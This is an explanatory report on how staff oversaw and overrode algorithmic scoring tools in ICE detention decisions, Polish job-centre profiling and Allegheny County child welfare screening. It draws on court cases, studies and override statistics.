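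Since 2013, ICE officers have used a scoring tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, ICE removed the release recommendation from the tool's software without telling the public, and the share of people it released fell by about half. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, had added a release recommendation through a public statute.

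### What officers entered and who decided

The tool came out of a 2009 federal review that found poor oversight and abuse in immigration detention. ICE began testing the tool in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013 (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*). Advocates for immigrants hoped it would keep low-risk people out of detention.

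ICE normally has 48 hours after an arrest to make its first decision. An officer interviews the person and enters the answers, and the tool adds criminal and immigration records from government databases. The assessment has four parts:

- Special vulnerabilities, such as serious mental illness, disability, pregnancy or being someone's only caretaker.
- Grounds for mandatory detention, such as a final deportation order.
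- Risk to public safety, which depends on how many offenses the person has committed, how serious they were and how recent.
- Flight risk, which originally depended on such things as family ties, a stable address, a lawyer and permission to work.

The tool rates public safety risk and flight risk as low, medium or high, and the combination determines the recommendation. The original version had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on a bond of a stated amount, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

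The officer marks whether they agree with the tool's recommendation and must explain any disagreement in writing. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision, so the officer cannot override the tool without the supervisor's consent.

A person in detention can ask an immigration judge for release, but the hearing may be weeks or months away. The judge never sees the tool's result (Evans and Koulish, 2020, *Manipulating Risk*), so ICE does not have to defend its scoring at the hearing.

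### From four recommendations to two

Evans and Koulish needed more than six years of requests, appeals and litigation to get information about how the tool worked. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, at first replied that it had no records describing the scoring. The researchers also asked for the evidence used to choose and weight the risk factors, but received none.

ICE used 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016, according to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019). In January 2014, ICE gave criminal records more weight, so that fewer people counted as a low risk to public safety.

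ICE made a larger edit in February 2015, rewriting the scoring to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Flight risk then depended mainly on how recently someone had entered the country or received a deportation order, and family and community ties hardly counted. ICE also removed the bond recommendation and kept the release recommendation only for people with both a low flight risk and a low risk to public safety. The new scoring was more lenient in one respect, because most traffic offenses no longer raised the public safety score.

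On June 5, 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the release recommendation too. After that, the tool could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

The New York Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, obtained ICE's records of custody decisions in the New York City area, and Koulish and Evans analyzed them. The table covers people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, and "low-risk" means low on both scales. The 2019 figures cover only part of the year.

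| Year | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended bond | ICE released | ICE set bond | Low-risk people ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% | 26% | 19% | 22% | 44% |
| 2014 | 7% | 15% | 26% | 14% | 35% |
| 2015 | 4% | 1% | 6% | 2% | 76% |
| 2016 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 61% |
| 2017 | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| 2018 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 96% |
| 2019 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 96% |

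The largest drop in New York came in 2015, two years before the release recommendation disappeared. That year's edit to the tool probably contributed, since staff almost never set a bond once the tool stopped recommending one. But the new priorities also affected whom ICE arrested, and the number of cases in the table's data halved between 2014 and 2015, so the edit may not explain the whole drop.

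In the early years, New York released many more people than the tool recommended. In 2014, it released 1,025 people, although the tool recommended release for only 292. Many of the others were probably among the 966 cases that the tool referred to a supervisor.

### Hausman's before-and-after comparison

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions before and after the day the June 2017 edit took effect, to isolate the edit's effect. This design, called a *regression discontinuity in time*, tests for a sudden jump at a known date. A gradual trend, such as a slow change in whom ICE was arresting, should not cause such a jump.

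An edit to the tool cut the chance of release, with or without bond, from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. It also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After the edit, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Someone the tool would have recommended releasing on June 4 was no more dangerous on June 6. If staff had been judging each case on its merits, they would have overridden detention recommendations much more often, because these now covered people who would previously have received a more lenient recommendation. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the recommendation.

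A hypothetical calculation shows how releases can halve even though staff hardly change their habits. Suppose ICE arrests 1,000 people in the month before the edit and 1,000 in the month after. Staff release 40 percent of the people the tool recommends releasing. In both months, supervisors release 30 percent of the people the tool refers to them. Staff override 1 percent of detention recommendations before the edit and 3 percent after.

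| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor decides | 210 | 63 | 70 | 21 |
| Detain | 690 | 7 | 930 | 28 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 | 49 |

Overrides of detention recommendations have quadrupled in this example, from 7 to 28, but they replace only a small part of the lost releases.

Hausman's comparison assumes that nothing else affecting releases changed on the same day. If managers also told staff around June 5 to stop releasing people, the estimate would include the effect of that instruction. ICE changed the flight-risk scores in the same edit that removed the recommendation, so Hausman cannot tell how much each change contributed to the fall in releases. The data also lack demographic information, so they do not show whether the edit affected some nationalities or races more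 than others.

### How a software edit changed policy

Before the edit, an officer who wanted to detain someone despite a release recommendation had to explain why. The edit removed release recommendations, so an officer who wanted to release the same person often had to write the explanation instead. ICE shifted this burden without changing the regulations.

An open order to detain everyone would have been easier to challenge, because it would have contradicted the requirement to consider each case. After the edit, staff were still formally free to release anyone eligible, and ICE's lawyers later relied on that freedom in court. Hausman concludes that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes.

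Unlike Kentucky's judges, ICE's staff answer to superiors, and Hausman suggests that this may have given the tool's recommendations extra weight. An officer could reasonably take the edit as a sign of what headquarters wanted.

### Staff overrode release but not detention

Before June 2017, according to Hausman, ICE officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time and virtually never overrode its detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers almost never overrode a tool's recommendations to detain. Judges often depart from recommendations in both directions.

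Koulish and Calvo found a similar pattern in records of 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016. Officers disagreed with an early version of the tool in 33 percent of cases with a low public safety risk and 18 percent of those with a high one. In the version that ICE used before the 2016 election, the figures had fallen to 20 percent and 2 percent.

Koulish and Calvo interpret the gap as evidence of "punitive bias". They split it statistically into a part that measured features of the cases can explain, such as flight risk and the office's caseload, and a remainder that they attribute to the officers' attitudes. In the later version, the remainder was 9.9 of the gap's 18.6 percentage points. The remainder can also reflect relevant facts missing from the data, such as details of someone's record. Some people with a low public safety risk had a high flight risk and a detention recommendation,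 so an officer who disagreed with the recommendation may have wanted to release them. Hausman's figures are clearer on this point because they separate overrides by what the tool recommended.

Political events also affected how often officers disagreed with the recommendations. On September 26, 2016, the union representing ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers had been disputing the recommendations in about 26 percent of cases with a low public safety risk, but they disputed 43.5 percent the day after the announcement and 53.1 percent the day after that. The increase was short-lived. The mix of people under arrest is unlikely to have changed that much in two days, so at least some of these overrides probably expressed officers' political views.

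Officers are blamed mostly for mistaken releases, so fear of blame would push them in the same direction even without politics. The plaintiffs in the New York lawsuit alleged that immigration judges granted bond in about 40 percent of bond hearings. If so, many of the detentions were probably unnecessary, but officers would seldom face consequences for them.

### Changing the tool to match the staff

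ICE measured the tool's performance partly by how often staff overrode it. According to Koulish and Evans, this gave the tool's designers a reason to make its recommendations match what supervisors already wanted. Because staff objected mostly to leniency, reducing overrides meant making the tool harsher.

The best evidence is a January 2014 memo from ICE headquarters to its field offices, quoted by Koulish and Calvo. In it, headquarters said that the new scoring would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were making, and that ICE intended a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations" (RCA is ICE's abbreviation for the tool). One of the scoring changes gave more weight to criminal records.

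The evidence that overrides contributed to the June 2017 edit is more circumstantial. In New York, supervisors overrode about 15 percent of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February 2017 and almost 40 percent in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, after the edit stopped the tool from recommending release. Koulish and Evans conclude that the overrides contributed to the edit. But in February, the secretary of homeland security had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history. That instruction could have caused both the overrides and the edit.

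Pressure also came from above in 2015, when the scoring followed the president's priorities. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) describes "subversion" of the tool from both the top and the bottom of the agency.

A low override rate can also mislead if managers rewrite the recommendations to suit the staff, as may have happened when overrides dropped in June 2017. An outside auditor who saw only that rate would have concluded that the tool was working better in June than in May.

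### Did the tool bind the staff?

ICE never formally required its staff to follow the tool's recommendations. During the national launch, it told supervisors to override recommendations that conflicted with their office's existing policy on detention and bond, according to Evans and Koulish. Staff used this freedom and frequently overrode recommendations to release people.

Staff compliance with detention recommendations is weak evidence that the tool constrained them, because many probably wanted to detain people anyway. But Hausman's result is hard to explain if the tool had no influence. About 5 in every 100 people would have been released under the old version but kept in detention under the new one. Some staff were evidently willing to release people when the tool recommended it or left the choice open, but not when they had to override the tool to do it.

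These staff may have feared blame, wanted to avoid an argument with a supervisor, or believed the new recommendation. Supervisors were more willing to overrule releases, which points to the second explanation because an attempt to release someone was less likely to succeed. Hausman's data do not include what officers privately thought, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

The case also bears on how hard it should be to override a recommendation. Koulish and Calvo describe the original tool as a "nudge" intended to restrain harsh officers. For that purpose, overriding a release recommendation was too easy. If ICE had required approval from outside the local office, it might have released more low-risk people. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on a similar measure in policing, which found that when the New York City Police Department required more documentation for street stops,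 officers made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of searches.

After June 2017, however, a strict approval rule for all overrides would have made it even harder to release anyone. Making overrides difficult entrenches whatever the tool recommends, and ICE could change those recommendations without public notice. A rule that applied only to decisions to detain low-risk people would have avoided this problem, as long as ICE could not redefine who counted as low-risk.

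### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, whom ICE was holding without bond, sued on behalf of everyone in their position. They alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a secret "no-release policy" around the time of the June 2017 edit. The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, represented the plaintiffs.

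According to statistics from Hausman, then a doctoral student, the office released 16 percent of people and set bond for another 13 percent from January 2013 to June 5, 2017. From then until September 2019, it released under 2 percent and set bond for four people. Among those rated low risk on both scales, the share it detained without bond rose from 53 to 96 percent.

ICE denied that the policy existed. A deputy director of the New York office said that staff considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in fiscal year 2019 had a criminal conviction or pending charges. ICE's lawyers argued that a supervisor made the final decision after staff used the tool, that staff were departing from its recommendations more often, and that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors. Koulish and Evans's figures contradict the last claim, showing that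 referrals fell from 23 percent of New York cases in 2013 to 13 percent in 2018.

In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that none of this explained why releases had collapsed. ICE did not claim that the people it arrested had suddenly become more likely to have criminal records in 2017. Hellerstein wrote that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He considered it unnecessary to determine exactly when between 2015 and 2017 the change had occurred. The evidence was enough to decide whether a policy probably existed, but a comparison with the whole period since 2013 exaggerates the effect of the 2017 edit, because releases in New York had already fallen to about 5 percent by 2016.

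On March 31, 2020, Hellerstein ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those in force before June 6, 2017. About eight months later, an ICE official testified that the agency had made no substantive change to comply, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. Staff were still using the 2017 version of the tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE did not concede that it had ever had a no-release policy, but agreed not to adopt one (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement*, 2022). For three years, the settlement required the New York office to consider each person individually, train its officers, fill in a worksheet for every decision and send the plaintiffs' lawyers data from the tool.

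The settlement only required ICE to tell New York officers that the tool could recommend either detention or a supervisor's decision, that release was still "always available", and that the tool was "not the final decisionmaker". ICE did not have to restore the release recommendation and remained free to edit the tool again.

The reminder and the training had no measurable effect. Newsday reported that from March 2022 to February 2025, ICE released 0.8 percent of the people the settlement covered and set bond for 0.4 percent, even lower rates than before the settlement. On August 7, 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the agreement. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order required a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by one day for each day ICE failed to comply.

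These figures do not show whether staff would have detained everyone whatever the tool recommended, because the settlement had not made overriding it any easier. An officer who disagreed with a detention recommendation still had to persuade a supervisor. New York never tried restoring the release recommendation, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

ICE as an organization shows little sign of lock-in. It had edited the tool many times, and the defenses Hellerstein lists in the 2020 opinion do not include the cost or difficulty of returning to an older version. ICE seems to have kept the 2017 version because it suited the agency's detention policy.

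The data ICE had to supply under the settlement suggest the tool was still in use in early 2025. It is unclear whether ICE has changed its recommendations since 2022. Meanwhile, the government has tried to narrow who can be released. In 2025, the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, limited who could ask for a bond hearing. A federal court later overruled that decision, according to the New York Immigration Coalition's *Federal Court Protects Immigrant New Yorkers' Right to Bond*.

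By September 2026, hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the administration's "mandatory detention" policy, and the Supreme Court was likely to make the final decision, as Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*. If the policy survives, restoring the tool's release recommendation would not help the people the policy covers, because ICE would have to detain them.

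## Profiling of the unemployed in Poland

From May 2014 to June 2019, job centers in Poland used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The profile determined which kinds of help a job center could legally offer. Caseworkers could override the tool's recommendation but rarely did.

Unlike ICE, which kept its tool but changed the tool's recommendations, Poland gave up its tool after five years, following a court judgment that had little to do with how well it worked.

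The tool was a simple rule-based system, although at least one academic article mistook it for AI. It did not learn from data, and anyone with the scoring rules could have worked out a person's profile by hand.

### From 24 answers to a profile

Poland has about 340 local job centers. After someone registered as unemployed, a caseworker opened a questionnaire with 24 questions in the job centers' shared software. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as the person's age, sex and education. The caseworker asked the other 16 questions in an interview and chose the answers from fixed lists. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The software produced a profile only after every question had an answer.

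Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning that the person would be harder to employ. The software added up the points along two dimensions. "Distance from the labor market" covered factors such as age, education, disability and time out of work. "Readiness to enter or return to the labor market" covered the person's efforts to find a job, availability and reasons for registering. The software then multiplied the sums by set coefficients, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended profile I, II or III.

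Some of the answer options in the questionnaire went beyond what the law required of unemployed people. One question was about what the person would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the options included moving house, working abroad and working without a contract. In the ministry's handbook for caseworkers, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" was treated as a sign of a good attitude. Polish labor law requires a written contract, so willingness to work illegally counted in a person's favor.

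### How the profile limited the help

A statute set out the help available under each profile. In the table, the rules come from the government's description, and the time limits for each person's action plan come from *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020).

| Profile | Intended for | Help the job center could offer | Longest action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people who could look for work independently | Job offers; in justified cases, counseling and selected extras such as training or start-up money | 180 days |
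| II | People who needed intensive support | Almost everything in the statute | 540 days |
| III | People furthest from employment | Special programs, supported employment, work in social cooperatives and outsourced services; in justified cases, counseling | 720 days |

The profile a Polish caseworker accepted determined what an unemployed person was eligible for. Someone with profile III could no longer be sent on an ordinary internship, however suitable it was, and people with profile II still got help only if the job center had the money. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges can still choose any type of bail after hearing that a defendant is "moderate" risk.

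Programs for people with profile III hardly existed in many places, although the profile appears generous on paper. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that municipalities were not interested in running them with the job centers. According to Flaszyńska's figures, internship referrals made up 9.9 percent of the help that job centers gave to people with profile II and 0.8 percent for those with profile III. Even so, people with profile II mostly received job referrals and advice, and vocational training made up only 0.5 percent of their help.

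Unemployed people who refused profiling lost their unemployed status, and the free public health insurance that came with it, for 120 days the first time, 180 days the second and 270 days after that. There was no separate appeal against a profile. A person could ask the job center for a new assessment, but Niklas reports that the rules made it difficult to change profile.

### A formula fitted to a quota

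The labor ministry began work on the tool in June 2012, when more than 2 million people were unemployed. Ministry officials and staff from eight job centers wrote the questions and agreed on the points through discussion, without statistical analysis. They had a preliminary version more than a year before parliament passed the law the tool was supposed to apply.

In 2013, the ministry tested the questionnaire on almost 6,000 unemployed people in 24 job centers. A statistician then adjusted the formula until it put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the other two. An internal ministry report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". The split was not based on any estimate of how many people needed each kind of help.

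The quota helped the ministry manage a shortage of money. Before the reform, about 90 percent of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for employment programs, but fewer than 13 percent received a place in 2011. Under the quota, only 60 percent had access to the full range of help, so the shortage was less obvious.

In 2015, the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 without consulting parliament or the public. It estimated that the new formula would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of unemployed people, or several hundred thousand. Someone near a cut-off could move from profile III to profile II without any change in their circumstances.

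Niklas put the actual shares in early 2018 at 2 percent for profile I, 65 percent for profile II and 33 percent for profile III. Flaszyńska gives an average of about 80 percent for profile II over the tool's lifetime. The figures may differ because Flaszyńska counts the profiles that job centers assigned, while Niklas may be counting everyone on the register at one time, which gives more weight to people who stay longer. For example, out of every 100 new registrants, 5 might get profile I and stay for 3 months, 80 might get profile II and stay for 6 months, and 15 might get profile III and stay for 18 months. The register would then contain about 2 percent profile I, 63 percent profile II and 35 percent profile III.

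Nobody had estimated how the total from the ministry's formula related to a person's chance of finding work, so it was not a risk score in the usual sense. A job center also could not check whether someone belonged in profile III the way a court can check whether a released defendant came back for trial. This makes it hard to say whether caseworkers were right to follow the tool.

### Giving reasons only for disagreement

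Caseworkers had to justify their choice of profile only when it differed from the recommended one. ICE officers faced a similar rule, but they also needed a supervisor's consent.

Such a rule makes disagreement take longer, which matters in an understaffed office, and means that only overrides leave a written argument for someone to criticize later. Headquarters took an interest in these decisions, and in 2014 the ministry reported on the reasons for profile changes.

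The ministry could argue that discouraging overrides made treatment more consistent. Job centers had answered to local governments since 2000, so the ministry could not directly tell them how to distribute help, and two people in the same position could get different treatment in different counties. In 2015, the ministry reported that the tool's uniform criteria had greatly reduced this variation. Consistency is a benefit, but its value depends on the criteria, which the ministry had set to meet a quota.

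The ministry could have made the burden more equal by asking for reasons in every case, though busy caseworkers would probably have written stock phrases. It could also have asked for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the caseworker had followed the recommendation. That would have let managers check decisions without making disagreement more work than agreement.

### Why so few overrides?

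Caseworkers corrected fewer than 4 percent of profiles. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why caseworkers were reluctant to override the profiling tool even though they were critical of it. It found that the reluctance depended on policy and on the organization, and that caseworkers also worked around the tool without openly correcting it.

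This makes automation bias less convincing as the main explanation, but a caseworker can dislike a tool and still agree with most of its results.

The job centers' official opinions were also much more negative than the override rate suggests. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44 percent of staff found the tool useless in their everyday work, but the figure appears to come from a 2016 ministry survey of job centers, not of individual employees. According to the government's explanatory statement for its repeal bill, 44.6 percent of the 327 job centers that replied said profiling did not help them target assistance better, and another 21.4 percent found it hard to say. Each center gave one answer for all its staff, so the survey does not show how many caseworkers were dissatisfied.

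### Changing the answers

Some caseworkers got the profile they wanted by choosing answers that would produce it. Niklas writes that many treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected.

The fixed lists of answers left room for input adjustment. The questionnaire allowed only one answer for a person's main reason for registering. Someone might want both a job and health insurance, but under the handbook, only wanting help finding work counted as the right motive. A caseworker could truthfully enter either reason. As with the employment question in Virginia's pretrial checklist, it is hard to distinguish interpretation from input adjustment.

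A caseworker who chose the answers this way did not have to write a justification. The figure of under 4 percent excludes such cases, and nobody knows how many there were. Loan officers can adjust inputs in a similar way when an applicant's credit score is too low for a mortgage.

Unemployed people tried to influence their profiles too. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire began to circulate online and that some people answered so as to get profile III, hoping the job center would lose interest in them. Profile III freed them from the duty to look for work while they kept their health insurance. More resourceful clients could aim for profile II, which offered a wider range of help.

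Both kinds of adjustment affected the ministry's data. In the first half of 2019, 41 percent of people registering as unemployed gave health insurance as their main reason. That figure comes from the profiling interviews, so it partly reflects what clients and caseworkers expected each answer to lead to.

### What shaped the caseworkers' oversight

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their circumstances. The study identifies four types of factors that influenced how Polish caseworkers supervised the tool: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Evidence from the job centers suggests how each could discourage them from overriding it.

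The *policy* was ambiguous. Officially the tool only gave advice, but the law attached consequences to its result and caseworkers had to defend any departure from it. In an earlier study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also list electronic surveillance among the policy factors.

The *organization* influenced how much effort a caseworker could put into a difficult client. Local managers passed on the ministry's policy, and working conditions differed. Flaszyńska adds that job centers earned staff bonuses for getting a high share of participants into work. The bonuses led staff to focus on people who were easy to place, so a caseworker had little to gain by moving a hard-to-employ person from profile III to profile II.

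*Professionalism* includes the training and confidence to question a result. Flaszyńska argues that caseworkers had too little preparation for difficult interviews and often just read out the questions. They also complained that a profile prevented them from helping someone, although they had assigned the profile themselves and could change it. Flaszyńska takes this as a sign that many treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty. The complaints may also show how final a recommendation can seem once it has legal effects.

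The *technology* limited what caseworkers could know. In most of the job centers it inspected, the Supreme Audit Office found that unemployed people misunderstood some questions and that it was unclear how to interpret the suggested answers. According to the staff handbook, answers carried 0 to 8 points, but the ministry kept the points for each answer secret, so a caseworker could not tell which answer had put a client in profile III. Caseworkers were allowed to change the result but lacked some of the information needed for meaningful human review, which European rules on automated decisions also address.

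### The disclosure case and the Tribunal

According to a court record published by Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (NSA), the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organization, asked the ministry to disclose the points for each answer. The ministry had resisted calls for transparency because it thought unemployed people would manipulate their results. People were already doing this, but secrecy also kept honest clients from finding mistakes. In 2016, an administrative court ruled that the scoring formula was public information, and the ministry had to release it.

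In January 2014, before the system started, Panoptykon (2014) argued that the rules on citizens' personal data belonged in a statute passed by parliament. The ministry put them in a regulation instead. In December 2016, the ombudsman, an official who defends citizens' rights, took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal.

The judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), was unanimous. The judges struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling procedure by regulation, because rules on personal data had to be set by statute. They rejected the ombudsman's complaint about the lack of a separate appeal. The provision would lapse 12 months after the judgment was published.

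The Constitutional Tribunal therefore did not order Poland to stop profiling. Parliament could have written the missing rules into the statute, and the Sejm had told the Tribunal in 2017 that it considered profiling necessary but saw the need for such rules. But copying the list of data from the regulation into the statute would not have been enough. The Tribunal also warned lawmakers that profiling did not meet data protection standards, partly because unemployed people never gave explicit consent.

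The government chose to abolish profiling altogether. Parliament passed the repeal in April 2019, and job centers stopped assigning profiles in mid-June. People who had lost their unemployed status for refusing to be profiled still had to wait out the rest of their exclusion.

### Why removal was possible

The Tribunal's deadline removed the usual advantage of an existing system. If parliament had done nothing, the regulation would have lapsed and job centers would have lost the authority to assign profiles. Officials who wanted to keep profiling would have had to draft a new law and defend it.

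The job centers were unlikely to demand one. In the 2016 survey, 80.1 percent wanted changes to the profiling rules and 87.8 percent wanted changes to the help available under each profile. The ministry was apparently considering reform by then. Bodnar, the ombudsman, cited a May 2016 press report about it in a letter. A different government had introduced the system, which probably made it easier for ministers to admit that it had failed.

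Profiling was also easy to abolish at the system level. Caseworkers had continued to interview everyone, so job centers did not have to rebuild that skill. The ministry had designed the questionnaire and formula itself instead of buying them from a vendor. Abolition gave job centers more freedom and most clients more options, although people who had used profile III to be left alone lost that protection.

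By the time Poland abolished profiling, a good labor market had left each adviser with fewer clients and more time for interviews, job centers told Flaszyńska. Abolition might have been harder in 2012, when high unemployment and scarce money had made sorting people attractive. These conditions coincided, so it is impossible to tell from the Polish case which mattered most.

European Union funding rules could have led Poland to keep profiling. The government expected that, to qualify for EU funds for 2021–2027, it would have to show that it was "profiling" job seekers and assessing their needs. But the draft rules did not define profiling, so the government reasoned that individual action plans would be enough.

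### What replaced the profiles

According to Flaszyńska, since June 2019 job centers have had to prepare an individual action plan within 60 days of a person's registration, taking into account their education, experience and ability to work. Job centers must contact the person at least once every 60 days and can revise the plan. Anyone can receive any help in the statute that suits them.

The old questionnaire remained in the software as an optional aid. The ministry removed the references to profiles, simplified the questions and let caseworkers type answers in their own words. Caseworkers no longer had to calculate a score, but the ministry kept the method for calculating the two scales, citing the need for reliable measurement.

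In January 2020, Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centers whether they could still identify people who were far from employment. All 317 that replied said they could. Their answers do not show whether unemployed people found work sooner, and the pandemic would soon have made a comparison difficult.

One job center told Flaszyńska that it had introduced its own letters: A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. Staff could still classify a client as a D, but this classification no longer prevented them from offering the client an internship.

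## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a scoring tool helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Staff investigate the highest-scoring reports by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must document why. Even so, supervisors have overridden this default far more often than Polish caseworkers corrected a profile. A technical fault during the tool's first 17 months let researchers check whether staff could tell when a score was wrong.

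### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, doctors, relatives and others call the county when they think someone is mistreating a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations that meet the legal definition of abuse. Most calls are mainly about neglect, and staff can choose whether to investigate those. Staff investigated about 44 percent of these neglect calls between 2010 and 2019, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). An investigator visits the home and may open a case for services. In severe cases, a court may order the child's removal.

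A call screener looks up the family's history and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The county's linked database covers earlier child welfare reports, courts, jail and behavioral health services. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) note that reading the full history of everyone named in one call could take hours. Before the tool, the county gave screeners little guidance on using these records and could not tell whether screeners had read them. Screeners almost never learned what later happened to a family, so they had little chance to improve.

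The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The screener researches the call and then runs the tool, which uses the linked records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it did not. Staff saw only the family's highest score for any child on either model, so if one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. Race is not an input, but some inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with race.

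### The default for the highest scores

In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more for any child produced the label "mandatory screen-in", which meant the county should investigate. Despite the name, a supervisor could close the case if they documented their reasons. Later versions use the label "high-risk protocol" and show it without the score.

In November 2018, the county added a "low-risk protocol", which recommends against investigating low-scoring families without young children. Staff can override it without a supervisor's approval. For scores in between, the tool shows the number and makes no recommendation.

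The extra burden therefore falls only on a decision not to investigate a high-scoring family. The county could defend this imbalance because leaving a child in danger is usually worse than an unnecessary investigation. But an investigation can be traumatic, and it is often the first step toward further state intervention in a family.

### How often supervisors overrode the default

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff investigated 66 percent of the cases labelled mandatory between August 2016 and December 2017 and overrode the label in the other 34 percent.

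Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, report a rate of 21.0 percent for August 2016 to May 2018. They counted 15,182 children in the mandatory group, counting each child once per report. They used recalculated scores, which sometimes differed from the ones staff had seen.

The 21 percent figure may be too low. The county later told the researchers that the data contained errors and gave them a corrected dataset. Staff investigated 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children in the original data, but 50.2 and 43.1 percent in the corrected data. If staff investigated a smaller share of children overall, they probably investigated a smaller share of the mandatory group too.

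Even an override rate of 21 percent is more than five times the Polish rate, so requiring people to give reasons does not always make overrides rare. The tool did influence decisions, though. Before August 2016, staff investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71 percent. The increase combines the effects of seeing a high score and of the default, which cannot be separated with these data.

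### A fault that tested workers' judgment

When staff investigate a high-scoring family, they may be following the score, or they may have reached the same conclusion from the same records. Miscalculated scores help distinguish these explanations because the error changes the number staff see without changing anything about the family.

During the tool's first year and a half, database queries sometimes returned zero even when a family had a record. Most of the resulting scores were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues used these errors, which would have been unethical to create on purpose, to compare the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

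Workers relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which families to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 percent of the others.

Staff also overrode the default more often when it was wrong. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34 percent of all cases with that label, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval. The fault also hid the label in some cases that should have had it. Staff investigated these about as often as the cases that did show it, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

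The investigations suggest that the workers' doubts were often justified. Investigators do not see the score, so it could not directly influence their conclusions. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county accepted for services more than half of the cases whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others.

This is good but limited evidence that staff were still exercising judgment. The fault often hid records that workers could look up themselves. Workers might not notice as easily if the model gave correct information too much weight. They were also worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except among the highest scores. The corrected score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong.

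De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff benefited from having access to the original records and from having learned to make decisions before the tool existed. The second advantage may be fading. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Four of the screeners had never done the job without the tool.

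### Did workers reduce racial disparities?

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population is Black, but more than half of the child welfare reports the county receives involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues found that staff using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap in investigations than a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more would have.

In April 2022, shortly before the study's publication, the county objected to the data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis with the county's corrected dataset and published the results as an *Extended Analysis*. The main finding held, but the accuracy comparison reversed.

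| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black-white gap in investigations before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Gap if the county had followed the score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
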